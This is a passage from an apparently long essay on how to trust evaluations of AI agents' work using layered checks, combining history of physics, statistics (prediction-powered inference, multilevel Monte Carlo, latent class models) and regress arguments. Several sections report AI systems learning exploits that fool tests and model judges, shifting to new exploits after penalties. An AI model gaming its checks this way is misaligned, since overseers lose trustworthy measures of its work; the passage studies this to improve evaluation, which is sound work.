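Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, replied that the critics had grounds for doubting Weber that did not depend on knowing whether gravitational waves existed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he and Slobodan Perović describe how the critics calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. The critics detected these pulses, but Weber could not, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. They also applied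 his method to their own data, in case it was better at finding real waves, and still found none. Weber had also admitted to a programming error that produced false signals, and he had once reported matching signals from two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart.

Collins answers that calibration need not have ended the dispute, because one can question whether an electrical pulse acts on a bar as a gravitational wave would. Weber could have held out longer by refusing the test. Collins thinks Weber could also have rejected tests that used the gravity of moving masses close to the bar, since their pull differs from a wave arriving from space. Collins denies saying the critics behaved irrationally.

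Collins is right that no test can force a determined scientist to give in. But if Weber had refused the test, he would have had to explain why his equipment could detect waves from space but miss a pulse of known energy, and he would still have had to account for the four-hour gap. Franklin also considers the case unusual, because in most experiments it is clear whether the test signal is a fair substitute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins accepts that the circle was "readily broken" for a type of laser he had studied, because everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete.

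*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) treats the dispute as both social and evidential. The data alone may not have ended it, but physicists had good reasons to find the critics more credible. This view seems fair and is compatible with Chang's account. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), cites Chang in arguing that scientists stop such a regress by making tentative assumptions, which they can revise if later results conflict with them.

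A much more sensitive kind of detector picked up gravitational waves in September 2015. Collins was persuaded within days. He expects physicists will now be able to judge new detectors by whether they find the waves, much as anyone can judge the laser by aiming it at concrete.

### Heat does not adapt to the thermometer

Regnault could take as many readings as he liked without changing how mercury or glass expands. But training changes an AI system toward whatever its checker rewards, so the checker can become less accurate even though nobody has altered it, as Egashira and colleagues found.

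This makes agreement between checks less reassuring than agreement between thermometers. The five gases shared an error of two or three degrees, and using them more often would not have increased it. Training can steer a system towards work on which two judges make the same mistake, as happened with the small Llama model whose learned tricks also fooled GPT-4.1. So two judges' agreement before training may be weak evidence of how well they judge the trained system's work.

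Repeated correction is also less dependable for outcome checks than for thermometers. Callendar and Le Chatelier's method shrank the same error in every round. When the Qwen team blocked one route to the published fixes, its model found another, so the next round had to correct a new error.

Finished solutions, however, no longer change. If a company stops training and sets aside 1,000 of them, it can compare hidden tests, reviewers and other judges on that set, much as Regnault compared thermometers. This works only if the company used none of those checks in training or to choose which version to keep. After further training, it would have to repeat the comparison on new solutions.

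## How many levels of checking an experiment needs

A company that has set aside finished solutions can run a cheap check on many of them and have engineers read only some, to measure how far off the cheap check is. Statisticians have worked out how to combine the two sets of results and how to divide the budget between them, so part of the question of how many levels an experiment needs has a numerical answer.

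### Correcting a cheap check with a few costly ones

Suppose the company wants to know what share of its agent's solutions engineers would accept. It runs hidden tests on 2,700 solutions, and 62% pass. It then picks another 94 at random, tests them and has engineers review them. The engineers reject 16 that passed the tests and accept none that failed, so in this sample their acceptance rate is 17 percentage points below the pass rate. The company therefore estimates that engineers would accept 62 − 17 = 45% of the agent's solutions.

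Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, write it as follows, where $X_1$ is the costly verdict, $X_2$ the cheap one, $n$ items have both and $N$ others have only the cheap one:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\text{mean of } X_2}_{N \text{ items}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of } (X_1 - X_2)}_{n \text{ items}}.$$

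On average the cheap verdicts cancel out, leaving the mean of the costly ones, however bad the cheap check is. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves that, in a related design, even a labeller that knows the right answers and chooses its own to mislead can't bias the estimate, although it can force the researcher to buy a larger number of costly labels. The protection comes from choosing at random which items get the costly check. If the engineers reviewed only solutions that looked odd, and the calculation didn't account for that, the correction would be wrong.

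A researcher can also multiply the cheap verdicts by a weight $\lambda$ in both places. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 is the same as leaving out the cheap check, and a well-chosen $\lambda$ never does worse than that.

### A cascade of three checks

The same trick works again if a third check costs more than the tests but less than the engineers. The middle check corrects the cheapest, and the costliest corrects the middle one. Leaving out the weights, and writing $X_3$ for the cheapest verdict, the cascade is

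$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\text{mean of } X_3}_{M \text{ items}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of } (X_2 - X_3)}_{N \text{ items}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of } (X_1 - X_2)}_{n \text{ items}},$$

where each mean comes from its own sample. If 62% of solutions pass the tests, a language-model reviewer accepts 11 points fewer than that, and engineers accept 6 points fewer than the model, the estimate is again 45%.

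Cowen-Breen and colleagues built a more general method, which chooses how many verdicts to collect from each combination of checks and how to weight them. In each of three test tasks, they started with 250 items that had a verdict from the top check, then spent a further budget on cheaper model judges.

- On Chatbot Arena, they estimated how often people preferred one older model's answers to another's. The cheaper judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and the less expensive Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pro's verdicts correlated with people's no better than Flash's did, so using Pro alone was never the best choice at any budget.
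- On ProcessBench, they estimated the share of mathematical solutions that were correct. They interrupted Gemini 2.5 Pro after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning and treated these as four judges. Longer reasoning improved the correlation with the labels but didn't generally reduce the bias, which the correction removed anyway. As the budget grew, the method moved from the shortest reasoning to something close to a cascade.
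- For the third task, they checked generated biographies of 524 computer scientists against known facts. The cheaper judges were small models that debated one another in groups of up to three.

Their method had a lower error than every simpler scheme at every budget on all three tasks. The best set of checks changed with the budget, so even a single task had no one right number of levels. Because the 250 top-level verdicts were fixed, the experiments show how to divide money among cheap checks but give little evidence about when to pay for another human verdict. In the biography task, the "truth" was a majority vote of five answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier work had found that such votes match people's verdicts more than 95% of the time, so a very precise estimate of the vote could still be a few points away from what people would say.

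### Dividing the budget

Let $V_0$ be the variance of one cheap verdict and $V_1$ the variance of the difference between a costly and a cheap verdict on the same item. With $N_0$ and $N_1$ items and costs of $C_0$ and $C_1$ each, the estimate's variance is $V_0/N_0 + V_1/N_1$. Spending a little more on either level lowers the variance by $V/(CN^2)$ per unit of money. At the best split these amounts are equal, because otherwise moving money from one level to the other would help. Therefore

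$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \frac{\sqrt{V_1/C_1}}{\sqrt{V_0/C_0}}.$$

If the variances are equal and the costly check costs 100 times as much per item as the cheap one, the costly check should get a tenth as many items and ten times as much money.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive this square-root rule for a slightly different method, which learns to convert a cheap judge's scores into a costly judge's. They point out that at the best split, each level's share of the spending equals its share of the variance. In one of their setups, a cheap judge scored 1,000 answers, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, also scored 50 of them. GPT-5's scores were treated as the truth. GPT-5 took about 44% of the spending, but the small number of its scores accounted for 90% of the uncertainty. By the rule, GPT-5 should have scored about 17% of the answers instead of 5%.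 Landesberg and Narayan kept to 5% because that ranked the systems well enough and cost less.

Now take an invented company with $5,000 to spend. Tests cost $0.10 per solution and 60% of solutions pass. Engineers cost $50 per solution and accept 70% of what passes and nothing else, or 42% overall. A yes-or-no verdict that is "yes" with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the tests have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The two checks disagree on 18% of solutions, always in the same direction, so the difference has a variance of 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. The exact formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same figure. Each reviewed solution also needs a test, which brings its cost to $50.10. The rule then gives

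$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \frac{\sqrt{0.1476/50.10}}{\sqrt{0.24/0.10}} \approx \frac{0.0543}{1.549} \approx 0.035.$$

The budget buys about 94 reviews and 2,700 tests in that ratio. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{2700} + \frac{0.1476}{94}} \approx 0.041,$$

or 4.1 percentage points. If the company had spent everything on 100 reviews and ignored the tests, the standard error would have been 4.9 points. It would have needed about 147 reviews, costing $7,350, to match the combined estimate.

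### Why the tests save so little

Even with free tests, the standard error would be 3.8 points, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which passing solutions the engineers would reject, and the test results contain no information about that. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (Giles, 2013) gives the general limit: if the cheap check's average is known exactly, the best weight multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks. Here $\rho$ is about 0.69, so about half the variance would remain. The best weight here is 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 3.7 points at the company's actual budget.

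The square-root rule has saved far more in finance. A bank can value an option by simulating thousands of random price paths and averaging the payoffs. Short time steps make each simulation accurate but slow. In *Multilevel Monte Carlo Path Simulation* (Giles, 2008), most simulations use long steps, and progressively fewer use shorter ones to correct them. If $P_0$ is the payoff with the longest steps and $P_L$ the payoff with the shortest, then

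$$\text{mean}(P_L) = \text{mean}(P_0) + \text{mean}(P_1 - P_0) + \dots + \text{mean}(P_L - P_{L-1}).$$

This is the same sum as in the cascade. The gain comes from running the long-step and short-step versions on the same random path, so they give almost the same payoff. For one option, the variance of the finest difference was more than 1,000 times smaller than that of the payoff itself. At the strictest accuracy, the method was over 60 times as efficient as ordinary simulation. In the company's case, the difference between the engineers' verdicts and the test results has 61% of the variance of the verdicts themselves.

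A better cheap check would help more than extra tests. Suppose a language-model reviewer costs $1 per solution, accepts 42% of solutions, and accepts none that fail the tests. It wrongly accepts 4% of all solutions and wrongly rejects another 4%, judged against the engineers' decisions. Replacing the tests with this reviewer lowers the standard error to 3.55 points. Keeping the tests as a third level below the reviewer, without weights, gives a slightly higher error of 3.65 points.

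Giles's formula explains why. The cost of reaching a given accuracy is proportional to

$$\left(\sum_\ell \sqrt{V_\ell C_\ell}\right)^2,$$

so an extra level pays only if it makes the sum smaller. The model reviewer alone contributes 0.49 to the sum. Tests plus the correction from tests to reviewer contribute 0.56. With well-chosen weights the third level would help, but hardly enough to notice.

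The company could save more by sending engineers only the solutions that passed and assuming the engineers would reject all the others. With the same 94 reviews, the standard error would be 2.9 points. METR made this assumption when it counted failed patches as unmergeable, and its own check found a possible exception among 27 issues. The assumption reduces the sampling error, but the standard error does not reflect any bias it introduces.

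### When another level at the top is worth paying for

All these estimates are unbiased only relative to the top check. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, which studies how language models label online comments, the estimated risk ratio for contagion is near 1.63 if each gold label comes from one rater and 2.39 if it comes from all the raters. Each estimate is unbiased for the question its labels define, but more labels of either kind would not show which question is right.

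Some work on evaluation budgets avoids this problem by assuming that every judge is right on average. Under that assumption, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, prove that it is best to buy all the verdicts on an item from the judge whose cost times variance is lowest, so no ladder is needed. They call the assumption an idealisation that may be roughly true after calibration. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, compare $5 for a human judgement with $0.01 for a model's, and reduce the model's random errors by asking it repeatedly. Repetition doesn't remove the model's consistent mistakes, and this bias is the reason to add a higher level of checking.

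To see when a higher level of checking is worthwhile, suppose the company could put a solution into real use for a month at a cost of $500, and that 10% of all solutions would satisfy the engineers but then fail in use. Without these trials, the company's estimate would be 10 percentage points too high, in addition to any sampling error. The trials would remove the bias relative to real use but use up most of the money.

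| Budget | Typical error with engineers at the top | Typical error with real use at the top |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10.8 points | 14.0 points |
| $9,000 | 10.5 points | 10.4 points |
| $20,000 | 10.2 points | 7.0 points |

Each figure is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared sampling error. Below about $9,000, the company does better to stop at the engineers, despite their bias. Above that, it does better to add the extra level, and spending only on more reviews achieves almost nothing. If the bias were only 3 points, the extra level would rarely be worth adding.

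The company can't know the 10% in advance. If it did, it could subtract it and skip the trials. Instead, it has to judge how large a bias is plausible and whether a bias that large would change its decision. The estimate is 45% with a standard error of 4.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 53%. If the company would release the agent at any rate above 20%, only a large error by the engineers would change the decision. If its threshold is 35%, a bias of a few points could reverse it.

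Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Bias*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm for choosing among several options. The algorithm widens the cheap check's margin of error by a known limit on that check's bias. If an option still looks worse than the best one, the algorithm drops it without a costly check. It runs the costly check on a remaining option once more cheap checks would no longer narrow the margin enough. The algorithm's guarantees require the limit on the bias to be correct, and few developers have a limit they could defend.

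Giles can estimate the remaining bias. In theory, making the steps in his simulations four times shorter makes the error about four times smaller, so the error left after the last correction is about a third of that correction. He adds levels until this is small enough. No such theory connects tests, engineers' judgments and real use. An 18-point gap between tests and engineers' judgments is compatible with almost any gap between those judgments and real use, and in the heart-drug trial the final check reversed the conclusion drawn from the check below it.

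### Before and after a penalty

A developer who penalises an exploit wants to know whether the system got better, which is a question about a change. If $c$ is the average verdict of a cheap check, $k$ that of a costly one, and $g = c - k$ the gap between them, then

$$\Delta k = \Delta c - \Delta g.$$

If the gap stays the same, the last term is zero and the cheap check measures the improvement correctly, however biased it is. Many comparisons therefore don't need an accurate check. But exploit migration changes the gap, because the cheap check catches the old exploit but misses the new one.

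Suppose that before the penalty, 60% of solutions pass hidden tests and engineers accept 42%. After the penalty, any of these could happen:

| After the penalty | Pass tests | Gap | Engineers accept | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap unchanged | 70% | 18 points | 52% | +10 points |
| New exploit passes the tests | 70% | 30 points | 40% | −2 points |
| Old exploit had inflated the test score | 55% | 5 points | 50% | +8 points |

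The tests can't distinguish the first two cases, and in the third the test score falls even though the system has improved, so the company has to measure the gap both before and after the penalty. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about prediction-powered inference in general, which assumes that the items with and without costly labels come from the same population. Reviews of the old system's solutions don't meet that assumption when the company evaluates the new system.

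Landesberg and Narayan measured how much a gap can change between systems. They had GPT-4o mini judge whether programs would pass their unit tests, and fitted a correction to its judgments using programs written by GPT-4o. The correction still worked when they gave GPT-4o different prompts. It failed for programs that GPT-4o mini had written itself, which the corrected judge overrated by 6.5 percentage points. The true pass rates were 87.4% for GPT-4o and 80.9% for GPT-4o mini, so the corrected judge would have rated them about equal. It overrated a system instructed to write buggy code by 28 points, which hid nearly all of that system's true shortfall of 31 points.

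These differences were between models and prompts, and a penalty may change a system less. But a penalty, unlike a change of prompt, also pushes the system away from behavior the check can detect. Landesberg and Narayan recommend buying a few expensive labels for each new system. If the correction fails, a developer should refit it or stop reporting absolute scores.

Measuring both gaps is expensive. If the company spends $5,000 before the penalty and $5,000 after, the standard error of the change is 4.1 × √2, or about 5.8 points. The change would have to be about 16 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the usual standard. Detecting a 10-point change would take about $26,000. Giving both versions of the system the same tasks should reduce the cost, because some tasks are hard for both. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free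 software that a company can use for these calculations before it spends anything.

### Exploits too rare to change an average

An exploit in 1% of solutions lowers the true success rate by at most one percentage point, which is too small to detect when the estimate has a standard error of 4.1 points. For rare exploits, it is more useful to ask how common one could be if reviewers have seen none.

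If an exploit has frequency $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random solutions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if 300 reviews turn up no exploit, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At $50 each, those reviews cost $15,000. The 94 reviews in the earlier example would establish only that the rate is below about 3%, which still allows some 30,000 exploits if the agent writes a million solutions.

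The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise the exploit. If they notice only half the cases, 300 clean reviews put the limit at about 2%, and if they never notice it, the reviews provide no evidence of how common it is. More reviews by the same people won't reveal an exploit they can't recognise, but reading the agent's transcripts might, at least for copied solutions.

### A rule to try on the cases

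The calculations suggest a rule that a developer could apply without knowing every variance. The developer would judge outcomes with the check one level above any used in training or selection, then audit a small sample of those verdicts with a better check. A check counts as used if it supplied the reward, helped train the reward model, or determined which version or which tasks to keep.

| Case | Highest check touched | Check above it | Audit of that check |
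|---|---|---|---|
| METR on SWE-bench Verified | Tests | Maintainers | 47 human patches |
| Gao and colleagues | Proxy reward model | Gold reward model | None |
| Raychev and colleagues | Gold judge, which chose each run's best moment | A larger outside model | None |
| Qwen's transcript monitor | The monitor | None for the reported rates | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer key, which helped choose the questions | Later expert reviews | Comparison among several reviewers |
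| Heart-drug trial | Extra heartbeats, which helped choose the patients | Deaths | Search for unreported deaths |

The audits mattered where someone did them, since METR's human patches and the search for unreported deaths both reduced the difference that the upper check had first shown. Under the same rule, the weak point in the creative-writing experiment is that the gold judge was also used to help select the policies it rated.

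The rule is too strict for proof checkers. A sound kernel won't accept an invalid proof however strong the training pressure, so money for a second check of a proof's validity is often better spent checking the theorem's statement. The rule is too lenient if "above" means only "more expensive". Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge was better than the training judge, but it used the same rubric and so missed what the rubric left out. The next level must be able to detect faults that the lower one can't. People can also count as touched by training without taking part in it. Wen and colleagues' new judges had not supplied the reward, but the models had learned to satisfy people like them, and only the answer key exposed the errors.

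A small audit can find only large faults. If a better check overturns 10% of the engineers' verdicts, all in one direction, an audit of 30 solutions estimates that bias with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect that the engineers are 20 points too generous, but not to tell whether they are 5 points too generous. When a decision depends on 5 points, the audit has to be large enough to count as a full level of checking, and the rule then requires another audit above it.

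Critics of the rule can go further and say that it fails in the situation that matters most, when all the levels share an error. Any method based on gaps between levels can find only errors on which the levels disagree. Giles admits that his algorithm has this weakness, and shows that someone could add to the payoff a component that averages zero at every level the computer simulates but not in reality. The algorithm would stop at the same level as before, with the wrong answer. An exploit that fools the tests, the engineers and the auditors would likewise lead the company to stop checking and accept a wrong result. Training could produce such an exploit even without using the upper levels, as when the tricks a small model had learned worked on GPT-4.1.

 

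Adding levels can't answer this objection, because the same thing could happen at any level. The rule's defenders can reply only that it makes such an exploit less likely to go unnoticed. Training puts the most pressure on the checks it uses, so a check that differs from them and played no part in training is a sensible next one to use. The cases support this, but they are a biased sample, since researchers are more likely to publish a more expensive check when it overturns a cheaper one. Nobody knows how often checking one level higher would find nothing new. Some statisticians do without a top level. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), for example, combines several imperfect measurements, but a company that uses such a method has to rely on assumptions about the checks' errors.

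## Whether results can be trusted when no check is final

A critic can ask what supports any assumption about the checks' errors, and then ask the same about whatever is offered as support. Philosophers have argued about this kind of demand since antiquity. More recently, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed ways to work without a final check.

### Stop, circle or go on forever

Suppose a man believes there is a poisonous snake under his bed because a neighbour told him one had escaped. The neighbour heard it from the police, who heard it from the zoo. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) uses a story like this to explain Agrippa's trilemma, named after an ancient Greek sceptic. If someone keeps asking the man for reasons, he can only stop at a reason he doesn't defend, argue in a circle, or give reasons without end. The ancient sceptics thought none of these could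 justify the belief.

AI researchers often stop at one check and sometimes use checks to verify each other in a circle. Gao and colleagues stopped at a gold reward model, and the Qwen team came close to a circle when they used tests and language models to check each other.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that a chain of reasons has to end in something certain. He accepted that knowledge of the world is only probable, but wrote in 1946 that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." His view has some appeal for outcome checks, because a developer can be almost certain that a program passed its tests this morning and much less certain that the program is good. On Lewis's view, the judgement that the program is good makes sense only because it rests on facts like the test result.

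Lewis also argued mathematically that a chain of claims must end in a certainty. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true if the next one is true. Lewis multiplied such chances together, so ten links would leave a probability of 60%, and 100 links less than 1%. In an endless chain, every claim would have a probability of zero, which is absurd.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, objected that this multiplication leaves out part of the sum. There could be a snake under the bed even if the neighbour was wrong, and that possibility adds to the probability. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake as Lewis in a 1948 book, and admitted it within weeks when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis didn't concede, and in 1951 he doubted that anyone could prove that an endless chain settles at a value other than zero. Reichenbach pictured knowledge as "an elastic net of probability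 relations, floating in open space", but he died in 1953, apparently without attempting the proof.

Even when a developer is certain that an output passed a test, someone still has to estimate the probability that the output is good. The test result can also be wrong, as when DeepSeek counted theorems as proved that Lean's kernel had never checked.

### What an endless chain can settle

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supplied the proof that Lewis had asked for. Let $p$ be the probability of a claim and $p'$ the probability of the claim that supports it. For example, the claim might be that engineers judged an agent's work accurately, and the support might be that an audit of those engineers was accurate. Let $a$ be the probability of the claim if its support is true, and $b$ its probability if the support is false. Adding the two cases gives

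$$p = a\,p' + b\,(1-p') = b + (a-b)\,p'.$$

Lewis had left out the term with $b$. The supporting claim has its own support, so the same formula gives $p'$ in terms of the next probability, and so on. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the same at every link. A change in the probability at the far end then shrinks by a factor of $a-b$ at each link, so in an endless chain the far end has no influence at all. The value at which the chain settles is the one that the formula leaves unchanged. Setting $p' = p$ gives

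$$p = \frac{b}{1-a+b}.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, this is $0.10/0.15$, or about 0.67. With $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, it is 0.5. The table shows the probability of the first claim when the claim at the far end is certainly true and when it is certainly false.

| Links | $a = 0.95$, $b = 0.10$ | $a = 0.99$, $b = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 or 0.10 | 0.99 or 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.87 or 0.26 | 0.97 or 0.03 |
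| 10 | 0.73 or 0.54 | 0.91 or 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.67 either way | 0.57 or 0.43 |
| Endless | 0.67 | 0.50 |

This refutes Lewis's argument, but it doesn't help a developer much. A real hierarchy of checks has only three or four levels, and with so few, trust in the results still depends almost entirely on the top check. The dependence is strongest when each check is a good guide to the one below it, because $a-b$ is then close to 1.

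A settled value doesn't have to be high, either. In an endless chain, the odds in favour of the claim are $b$ to $1-a$. To reach 95% confidence with $a = 0.99$, $b$ has to be 0.19, so the claim must have a nearly one-in-five chance of being true even if its support is false. With $a = 0.95$, $b$ would also have to be 0.95, so the support would make no difference.

The far end keeps some influence if the links approach certainty fast enough. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the first claim's probability is 3/8 plus half the probability at the far end, however distant that end is. A ladder of checks might behave this way if each check is much better than the one below. The first verdict's probability could then be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875, depending on a check that nobody reaches.

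The most serious objection is that $a$ and $b$ need grounds too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that such probabilities come from observation and experiment. That is reasonable for their example of bacteria inheriting a trait, since biologists can count bacteria. But for outcome checks, the regress argument calls into question the very probability that engineers are right when their audit was right.

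In the formula, confidence can come from a high $b$, which means that someone has reasons to believe the claim that don't depend on its usual support. A second check that works in a different way could provide those reasons.

### Accuracy without an answer key

Doctors often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test when no existing test is perfect. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can sometimes be used to estimate each other's error rates. The method applies equally well to two checks of an AI system's work.

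Let $g$ be the share of good work, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the two checks' false-positive rates, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ their false-negative rates. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the share of work that both accept is

$$g(1-n_1)(1-n_2) + (1-g)f_1 f_2.$$

The first part is good work that both checks accept, and the second is bad work that both accept. Similar equations give the shares of work that only the first check accepts, that only the second accepts, and that neither accepts. The four shares must add up to 1, so only three of the equations are independent, which isn't enough to find the five unknowns.

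A second group of work, with a different share of good work, adds three equations. If the checks have the same error rates in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, its share of good work, so there are six equations and six unknowns.

| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two checks, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Three checks, one group | 7 | 7 |
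| Two checks, two groups, error rates differ between groups | 6 | 10 |

The equations leave one ambiguity, because they fit equally well if good and bad work swap places and each check is usually wrong. To rule that out, a researcher has to assume that at least one check is better than chance, which is much weaker than assuming that the check is always right.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are close to these rates, but the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group, and the comparison covers only false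 negatives.

A year earlier, Dawid and Skene had published a related method, which *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes as estimating each annotator's reliability from disagreement. The usual procedure starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to reweight the votes, and repeats until the answers stop changing. Physicists corrected gas thermometers in much the same way, by repeated approximation.

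These methods are the best evidence that a check can be validated without a better check. But they work only if the checks' errors are independent, and an exploit can break that independence without leaving any trace in the data.

Suppose 70% of one agent's solutions are good, 20% are plainly bad, and 10% contain an exploit that fools both checks. For a second agent the figures are 30%, 40% and 30%. Each check accepts 90% of the good solutions, 90% of the exploits and 10% of the plainly bad solutions, and the two checks are independent within each group. Hui and Walter's equations then have an exact solution in which each check is wrong 10% of the time, and 80% of the first agent's work and 60% of the second's is good. The true shares are 70% and 30%. Testing more solutions wouldn't help, because the wrong answer fits the data perfectly. It also puts the gap between the agents at 20 percentage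 points instead of 40.

The assumption that error rates are the same in both groups is also a problem. If a company uses solutions from before and after a penalty as its two groups, any exploit migration the penalty causes would change the checks' error rates, and the company would have only six equations for ten unknowns.

### How often are checks independent?

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests. Language-model judges are probably more like the two skin tests. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes the judges' shared failures to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts.

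Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven families, all from 2024 and 2025. In the main experiment, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\varphi$, they are worth about as much as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

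independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges one adds, the figure can't exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The majority vote agreed with most people on 72% of the items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because people disagreed about many of the items too. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent judges when they compared pairs of answers on a benchmark with a fixed answer key.

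Using judges from different companies helped very little. Judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

A statistician can add correlations between tests to Hui and Walter's equations. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain that each correlation adds an unknown, which requires another test or another group. They also warn that the method can work very poorly when the disease is about equally common in the groups. The statistician has to know which tests are correlated, because there is rarely enough data to allow for every possible correlation.

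It is hard to tell from the data which tests tend to make the same mistakes. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Three standard diagnostics identified that pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model that assumed independence usually overestimated the share of patients the correlated tests detected, typically by about 9 percentage points and sometimes by nearly 40, because it counted their agreement as evidence that they were right.

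A developer can't establish that checks are independent only from how often they agree. Knowing how the checks work is a better basis for judging this. Running a program and reading the transcript of how an agent wrote it probably share fewer causes of failure than two language models reading the same code. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* avoids part of the problem by measuring the judges against a small set of labelled items, but those labels then serve as the top check.

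### An estimate with no last level

A cascade stops at a chosen level, which introduces bias. Rhee and Glynn (2012), in *A new approach to unbiased estimation for SDE's*, found a way to remove that bias. Like Giles, they were simulating random processes such as share prices, where a computer can't use infinitely short time steps. *Error analysis and optimal sample allocation for randomized unbiased estimation* (2026) calls their work a breakthrough that built on Giles's levels and an earlier idea for removing bias by randomisation.

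The trick is to choose the last level at random. Let $\Delta_0$ be the cheapest estimate, $\Delta_1$ the correction from the next level, and so on. If $q_\ell$ is the chance of getting as far as level $\ell$, and a run happens to stop at level $N$, the estimate is

$$Z = \Delta_0 + \frac{\Delta_1}{q_1} + \frac{\Delta_2}{q_2} + \dots + \frac{\Delta_N}{q_N}.$$

A correction that only a quarter of runs reach is given four times the weight in those runs. Every correction is weighted this way, so each counts exactly once on average, however few runs reach it.

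In the cascade, 62% of solutions pass tests, a language-model reviewer accepts 11 points fewer, and engineers accept 6 points fewer again. Suppose someone tosses a coin after the tests and again after the reviewer, continuing to the next check on heads and stopping on tails. Half the runs stop at the tests and give an estimate of 62%. A quarter stop at the reviewer and give $62 - 2 \times 11 = 40\%$. The last quarter reach the engineers and give $62 - 2 \times 11 - 4 \times 6 = 16\%$. The weighted average of these estimates is $31 + 10 + 4 = 45\%$, which is the engineers' acceptance rate, although no single estimate equals it. With more levels above the engineers, the same rule would average to the limit of the whole series, even though every run stops after a finite number of checks.

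The method has a price. Later corrections get larger multipliers, so the estimate varies wildly unless the corrections themselves shrink quickly. Suppose the average squared difference between neighbouring levels is multiplied by $r$ at each step, the cost by $c$, and the chance of getting that far by $s$. The variance stays finite only if $r/s < 1$, and the average cost only if $cs < 1$. Some value of $s$ satisfies both conditions only if

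$$rc < 1.$$

The average squared difference has to shrink faster than the computation grows. In a simulation, halving the time step doubles the computation. With a crude method, the average squared difference only halves, so $rc = 1$ and the trick fails, as *Unbiased Monte Carlo* (2014) notes. With a better method, it falls to a quarter, so $rc = 1/2$ and the trick works.

Ladders of AI checks don't seem to come close to meeting the condition. For yes-or-no verdicts, the average squared difference is the share of items on which two checks differ. In the invented company, the engineers' verdicts differ from the tests' on 18% of solutions. Verdicts from a month of real use differ from the engineers' on 10%, at ten times the engineers' cost, so $rc = (10/18) \times 10$, or about 5.6. To meet the condition, the verdicts from real use would have to differ from the engineers' on fewer than 1.8%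 of solutions. The last correction in the heart-drug trial wasn't small either.

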